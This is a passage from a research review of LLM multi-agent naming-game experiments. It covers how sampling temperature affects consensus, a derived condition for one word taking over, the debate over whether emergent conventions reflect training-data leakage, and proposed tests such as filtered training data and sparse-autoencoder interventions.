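The most detailed temperature experiment uses an older form of the naming game. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 14B at eleven temperatures from 0.05 to 2.0. Its main groups had 150 agents, any two of which could meet, and it repeated each setting 10 to 15 times.

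Each agent starts with an empty list of words. In a meeting, a program picks a random word from the speaker's list, or from a pool of 10,000 English words if the list is empty. The language model acts only as the listener. It sees its own list and the proposed word, and answers yes or no. If it answers yes, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If it answers no, the listener adds the word to its list if it is new. The group has agreed when only one distinct word remains.

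Two rates describe the listener:

π = probability of yes when the word is already on its list

φ = probability of yes when the word is not on its list

In the original game, which has no language model, π is 1 and φ is 0.

#### When one word takes over

When only two words remain, some agents have only A, some have only B and a share z have both. Let u be the share with only A minus the share with only B. Meetings between an A-only agent and a B-only agent leave this lead unchanged on average, as do meetings between two agents that have both words. The lead changes on average when a one-word agent meets an agent with both. For an A-only agent, the possible changes are:

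| Speaker and word | Answer | Probability | Change in A's lead, in agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-only agent proposes A | yes | π | +1 |
| Agent with both proposes A | yes | π / 2 | +1 |
| Agent with both proposes B | no | (1 − φ) / 2 | −1 |
| Agent with both proposes B | yes | φ / 2 | −3 |

The probabilities in the first row apply when the A-only agent speaks, and those in the other rows when its partner speaks. The last change is −3 because A loses one agent and B gains two. Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the results gives (3π − 2φ − 1) / 2. B-only agents produce the same result for B, so

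du / dt = (z / 2) × (3π − 2φ − 1) × u

with time measured in rounds of as many meetings as there are agents. A lead grows only if

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

Accepting known words helps the group agree, and accepting unknown words hinders it. The largest possible value is 2, when π = 1 and φ = 0.

For Llama at T = 2, π settled at about 0.55, while φ was about 0.50 early in the game. These values give 1.65 − 1.00 − 1 = −0.35, so a lead would shrink. φ fell as the game continued, and at this π the condition holds once φ is below 0.325. At T = 0.05, π was close to 1, so the expression approaches 2 as φ falls to zero.

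Phi-3 almost never accepted unknown words, so its condition is roughly π > 1/3, or 3π − 1 > 0. The condition held at T = 0.05, where π was about 0.75 and 3π − 1 was about 1.25, but not at T = 2, where π was about 0.30 and 3π − 1 was about −0.1.

#### Three responses to heat

Llama took longer to reach agreement at higher temperatures, and the fitted time increased about fourfold from the lowest temperature to the highest. Mistral hardly changed, because it accepted almost every known word and few unknown ones at every temperature.

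Phi-3 agents in groups of 150 agreed faster at high temperatures. At T = 2, the average agent's list never exceeded about four words and shrank to about one within roughly 10,000 meetings. At T = 0.05, the average list grew to about 34 words and still had more than 30 when the simulation ended after 175,000 meetings. De Nobili and colleagues attribute the slower agreement at low temperature to these long lists, which take many successful meetings to clear.

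The numbers for Phi-3 are hard to reconcile, though. The paper also reports only about seven distinct words in the group at T = 0.05, and no agent could have 34 different words if the whole group had seven. The mismatch could come from averaging different runs in different ways, or from a program that added repeated words to the lists.

The fitted trend for Phi-3 also suggests that higher temperature slows agreement, since its exponent is positive (0.43 ± 0.31). But the fit combines groups of 50 to 150 agents and includes settings in which some runs never finished, so it is weak evidence against the speed-up in the largest groups.

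#### Two apparent contradictions

According to the abstract, the groups always reached agreement, but the Phi-3 groups at T = 0.05 had not agreed when the simulation ended. Their condition was clearly positive, so they might have agreed eventually. The results don't prove a permanent split, but that is weaker than showing agreement in every case.

At T = 2, Phi-3 did the opposite, failing the condition but still reaching agreement. De Nobili and colleagues note that the condition is a sharp boundary only in an infinitely large group, and that the measured rates changed during the game.

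A rough calculation supports the group-size explanation. With π = 0.30 and φ = 0, about half the agents have both words when the rest are evenly split between them. One word's lead then shrinks by about 2.4% of its size per round, while chance moves it by about 7 percentage points in a group of 150. Chance can therefore carry the group to agreement despite the weak pull back towards an even split. The value of −0.1 is also close enough to zero that a small error in π could change its sign.

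#### What the game leaves out

The experiment measures how long agreement takes, not how often particular words win. The condition treats A and B alike, so it predicts whether a lead will grow but not which word will lead. The rates also average over all words, which would hide a preference for any one of them.

The wording of the listener's prompt is another weakness. It reads "Do we add w to the list?", with the proposed word in place of w. If the question is taken literally, the sensible answer is yes for a new word and no for a known one, the reverse of the original game's rule. The question also doesn't mention that the program deletes the rest of the list after a yes. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that another wording could change both rates, but they did not test one.

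### Two options with repeated influence

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, did record which of two options became more common. Agents on a square grid repeatedly chose yes or no after seeing the current answers of their four neighbours, at temperatures from 0.05 to about 3.2.

Raising the temperature weakened agreement in grids of Llama 3.1 8B agents but did not change which word they favoured. At temperatures up to 0.2, almost all the agents chose "yes". At 1 and above, only about 60% to 65% did. A fit to the lowest-temperature data implies that an agent would choose "yes" about 94% of the time even if all four of its neighbours had chosen "no". With a preference this strong, a reversal is unlikely in this model.

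Mistral grids agreed almost completely on "yes" even at a temperature of 3.2. This is surprising because rescaling the logits should, by itself, make a preference eight times weaker in log-odds at 3.2 than at 0.4. Truncation could explain the agreement if the program discarded "no" before applying the temperature.

### The missing experiment

The direct test is to run the two-word game at several temperatures and record which word wins. Tanaka ran a similar game in which copies of GPT-4o chose between "Dog" and "Cat", but kept the decoding settings the same throughout. The winner varied in groups of 8, while "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

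For {her, his}, the sweep needs few new calls to the language model:

1. Read the logits of both words for every record, in both orders of presentation, with truncation off. Probabilities stored at T = 0.5 also work if they are precise enough, since their log-odds can be multiplied by 0.5 / T. A value rounded to 0 or 1 cannot be rescaled.
2. At each new temperature, rescale the two orders separately, convert them to probabilities and then average them. If the log-odds of "her" are 4 in one order and −2 in the other at T = 1, its average probability is 55%. At T = 0.5 the correct average is 51%, but rescaling the 55% directly would give 60%.
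3. Simulate 1,000 games at each temperature with 24 copies and again with 10,000. Record the winner, the time to agreement and the number of unfinished games.
4. Repeat a few games with the live model at the lowest and highest temperatures.

With 1,000 finished games, the margin of error for the winning share is at most about 3 percentage points. The pair {her, his} is a good candidate for a reversal because, in the preprint, agreement on either word was stable in all four models, so a small change in the basins of attraction could change the winner. If Qwen and Phi still settled on "her" and GPT and Llama on "his" at every temperature, the use of 0.5 would not explain the split. If one model switched, the split would depend partly on temperature, even though temperature cannot reverse any of that model's individual choices.

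## Checking whether the model repeats what it has read about such games

Training data could affect the naming game through descriptions of similar games, as well as through how common "her" and "his" are. Textbooks and papers on coordination games, in which players gain by making the same choice, report that groups tend to settle on one option. A language model has probably trained on many such texts. If it recognises the game in its prompt, it may reproduce the published result. Researchers call this data leakage, which means that material in a test was also in the model's training data.

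In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raise this objection to Ashery and colleagues' study of letter choices. They argue that copies of a model working out a convention for themselves would look the same from outside as copies imitating what they have read.

### Asking models about the game

Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". The models ranged from small downloadable ones to GPT-4.1, and each answered ten times. GPT-4.1 then marked all the answers and quoted a passage to justify each mark, which the researchers checked by hand.

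Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful word. Fewer, though still many, predicted the global outcome. GPT-4.1 was right on all three points but did not use the term "naming game".

A model could give these answers without having read about any experiment. The rules reward matches, so someone who had never heard of game theory could work out that a successful word is worth repeating. The last question also presupposes that the game converges. The experiment therefore shows that models can describe the game correctly, but not whether they recall the answers or work them out from the prompt.

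### The objection about word lists

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the program makes agreement trivial. They found that the simulation code includes the deletion rule from the older naming game, in which players keep only the matching word after a success. If a copy has only one word left, it is unsurprising that the copy uses it again.

The original researchers responded to both objections in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game and say it does not solve the main problem. If one pair of copies agrees on Q and another pair agrees on M, a copy from the first pair will fail to match a copy from the second when they meet, and the rule does not favour either letter.

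It is unclear how much the deletion rule affected the language models. According to the reply, the study implemented it, but Ashery and colleagues describe deletion only for the theoretical model, and their prompt lists all the available words at every meeting. In Flint and colleagues' later simulations, most populations agreed without any word lists, so deletion is not necessary for agreement. The rule also cannot explain why all 40 groups of Llama 3 settled on M rather than Q, because it applies equally to both letters.

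### The reply to the leakage argument

#### One partner or a whole population

Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 seemed to take "globally" to mean agreement between two players. They asked eight models, five times each, whether the game was against a single player or a whole population, and the models chose a single player all 40 times. Since most research on the naming game involves large populations, they conclude that the models were probably not drawing on it.

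This is good evidence that the copies were not trying to bring about agreement across a population. But they could still have learned to repeat a successful choice from the large literature on two-player games, or they may just have read the two-player prompt correctly.

#### Sticking to the first success

According to GPT-4.1's output, rational players would "lock in" to their first successful choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that this would hinder agreement across a population, because different pairs succeed with different words at first. If every copy kept its first successful word, several words could survive indefinitely.

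Even after an earlier success, copies of Llama 3.1 usually switched words when the next partner disagreed.

The model might still have learned a less rigid strategy from the literature. For example, if copies repeat a word after a match and choose at random after a mismatch, the whole group eventually settles on one word by chance. The lock-in argument therefore counts against one remembered strategy but doesn't rule out others.

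#### Committed minorities

If a model were following a script towards a fixed word, a few stubborn opponents should not be able to change the outcome. The table gives the full results of Ashery and colleagues' test with planted copies, showing how many it took to overturn each agreement:

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
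| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The copies clearly responded to their partners, so they were not following a script that ignores the history of play. They could still have been following a remembered rule such as "copy what your partner has been doing", because planted copies would also influence players who follow that rule.

The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention is more informative. In human experiments, about 25% was enough. If the models were reproducing that finding, their thresholds should be similar, but they range from zero to 67%. A finding about minorities also wouldn't apply if a copy treats the game as having only one partner.

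#### The switch without planted copies

The zero in the table means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q on their own. Flint Ashery and colleagues think this directly challenges the leakage argument, because the textbook advice is to keep a word that works. But the researchers had written the agreement on Q into these groups' memories, so the result shows that such agreement is unstable, not that groups reach it through play and later abandon it.

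A small tendency to deviate could start the switch from Q to M. After two matches on Q, a copy of Llama 3.1 still chose M 1.1% of the time. A group of 24 makes 48 choices per round, so if the rate is similar after five matches, the group would produce about one deviation every two rounds. Each deviation can lead a partner to switch to M. General knowledge of coordination games gives no reason to expect this, or to expect agreement on M to hold while agreement on Q fails.

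### Why knowing the game does not pick the word

The payoffs are the same whichever word the players match on. A model that used only information about the game would treat Q and M alike, and each would win about half the runs. The probability that one letter would then win all 40 runs is about one in 550 billion.

The results for other word pairs are also hard to explain by knowledge of the game. Groups of Llama 3 settled on X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs for each pair, but on F over J in only 24 of 40, which could be due to chance. The model and the rules were the same each time, so the difference must come from how the model treats the words.

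The model could still favour a word because of where it has read it. Game theory examples often call the options A and B, which might make "A" more attractive in a prompt that looks like a game. Ashery and colleagues partly guarded against such associations by repeating the test with random six-character strings and with two rewritten prompts, and groups of Llama 3 still developed collective biases. Random strings have few associations, but the game is still recognisable.

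Leakage is a more plausible explanation for agreement itself, though there are simpler ones. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that the outcome follows largely from the payoffs, because the experimenter tells the copies to collect points and rewards them for matching. The groups tested by Minegishi and colleagues agreed even though the prompt mentioned no reward, so a habit of repeating words from the prompt may be enough to produce agreement.

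For the pair {her, his}, knowledge of the game could help explain why populations of each of the four models settle on a single word. It would not explain why some models settle on "her" and others on "his", unless the models had learned different things about those words in such games.

### Whether answers about a game reveal what drives play

Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a model can describe a game correctly and still play as if the prompt were new to it, though they concede that this is difficult to test conclusively. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a related problem in other games. Models often failed to choose the best move given their beliefs, whether the models stated those beliefs or the researchers inferred them from the network's internal activity.

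Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested whether recognising a game predicts how a model behaves in it. Twelve small downloadable models played five well-known games, including the naming game, and were asked separately whether they recognised each one. Recognition did not predict any of the measures of behaviour, but with only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

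The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had the same pretraining text as the tuned version but did not reliably repeat a successful word, so pretraining on text about coordination games was evidently not enough to make it follow the standard advice. Tuning may have taught the model to apply that knowledge, or to follow the payoffs in the prompt without using it.

In other experiments, recognition does seem to matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a review updated in September 2026, gave six recent models the instructions from 576 simulated social experiments. The models identified the purpose of the simulation in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a smaller pilot.

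The researchers then repeated an experiment on balance theory, which predicts, among other things, that the enemy of one's enemy becomes a friend. When the prompt listed who was friends with whom, 60.7% of the groups of three ended in a balanced state, compared with 34.4% when the models had to infer the relationships from conversation. Some models had mentioned the theory in their reasoning. But hiding the relationships also made the task harder, so recognizing the theory may not account for the whole difference.

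### Tests that could separate the explanations

#### Changing the payoffs

One approach is to change a familiar game so that the behavior reported in published studies is no longer the best choice. In the ultimatum game, one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally, neither player gets anything if the offer is rejected, yet people often reject offers below about 30. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the second player got 40 points for rejecting, which makes it sensible to reject any offer below 40.

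Only one of the 12 models, a small one trained to reason, moved its threshold to the right place. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if applying the human threshold. This looks much more like leakage than anything in the naming game does, and the literature does contain a specific number that a model could remember. Flint Ashery and colleagues likewise report that when they informally questioned models about the ultimatum game in 2024, most models' replies cited published research as the basis for their choices.

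Bin Tareaf also reversed the naming game so that players earned points for choosing different names, reports that conventions still formed, and treats this as evidence of robustness. The result complicates the leakage dispute, because copies that keep agreeing when they lose points for it are not following the payoffs. They could be repeating the usual version of the game from their training data, but they would also agree if they all strongly preferred the same name.

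The second explanation fits the other results better. In the standard game, six models reached agreement as early as the test could detect it. In the five models with detailed records, both players chose the first name in the list in all of the first 20 meetings. Bin Tareaf initially took this as evidence that the models were retrieving a known result.

But every copy had seen the ten names in the same order, and the program substituted the first name whenever it could not read an answer. After Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each copy and made the substitute random, those five models needed 75 to 129 meetings to agree instead of 50, but they still settled on the same name as before. The copies therefore shared a preference for the name itself, and the common order had made agreement faster.

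Ashery and colleagues shuffled their lists from the start, and most early meetings in their experiment failed, so this mistake does not explain their results. A reversed-payoff test of {her, his} would be more informative with a model that has almost no individual bias between the words. If its copies still agreed, a strong initial preference could not be the reason.

#### Unfamiliar games

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising the words would stop a model from recognising the game, and suggest inventing a new one. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, adds that researchers should first search major public datasets, such as Common Crawl, to confirm that the new game's payoffs and names do not appear there, though Teo does not run this search.

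A search can show that a particular description is missing, but not that nothing similar exists. Any game that rewards two players for matching is still a coordination game. A game different enough to avoid this problem might no longer measure how conventions form.

#### Filtered training data

The most direct test would be to train two models on the same text, but with documents about coordination games or conventions removed for one of them. Researchers could then extract each model's policy and use it to simulate populations choosing between the same pairs of words. If only the populations based on the model trained on the full text agreed on a word, reading about such games would be a cause of agreement. If both models' populations agreed, but on different words, the removed documents would have influenced which word won.

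No published study appears to have run the naming game on models trained this way, or trained only on text that predates game theory. Training a model large enough to follow the prompt is expensive. A filter would also miss everyday examples of coordination, such as drivers keeping to the same side of the road.

#### Changing the network's internal activity

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to look for the model's internal representation of a coordination game. Barrie and Törnberg suggest using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler components that researchers can often interpret. If a component responded to descriptions of coordination games, a researcher could suppress it and measure the probabilities for all 1,365 records again.

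If copies then stopped repeating successful words, the model's knowledge of such games would probably be causing the repetition. If the repetition continued but the copies settled on the other word, the component would be affecting the preference between the words. The researcher would also need to suppress unrelated components for comparison, because any damage to the network might disrupt its play.
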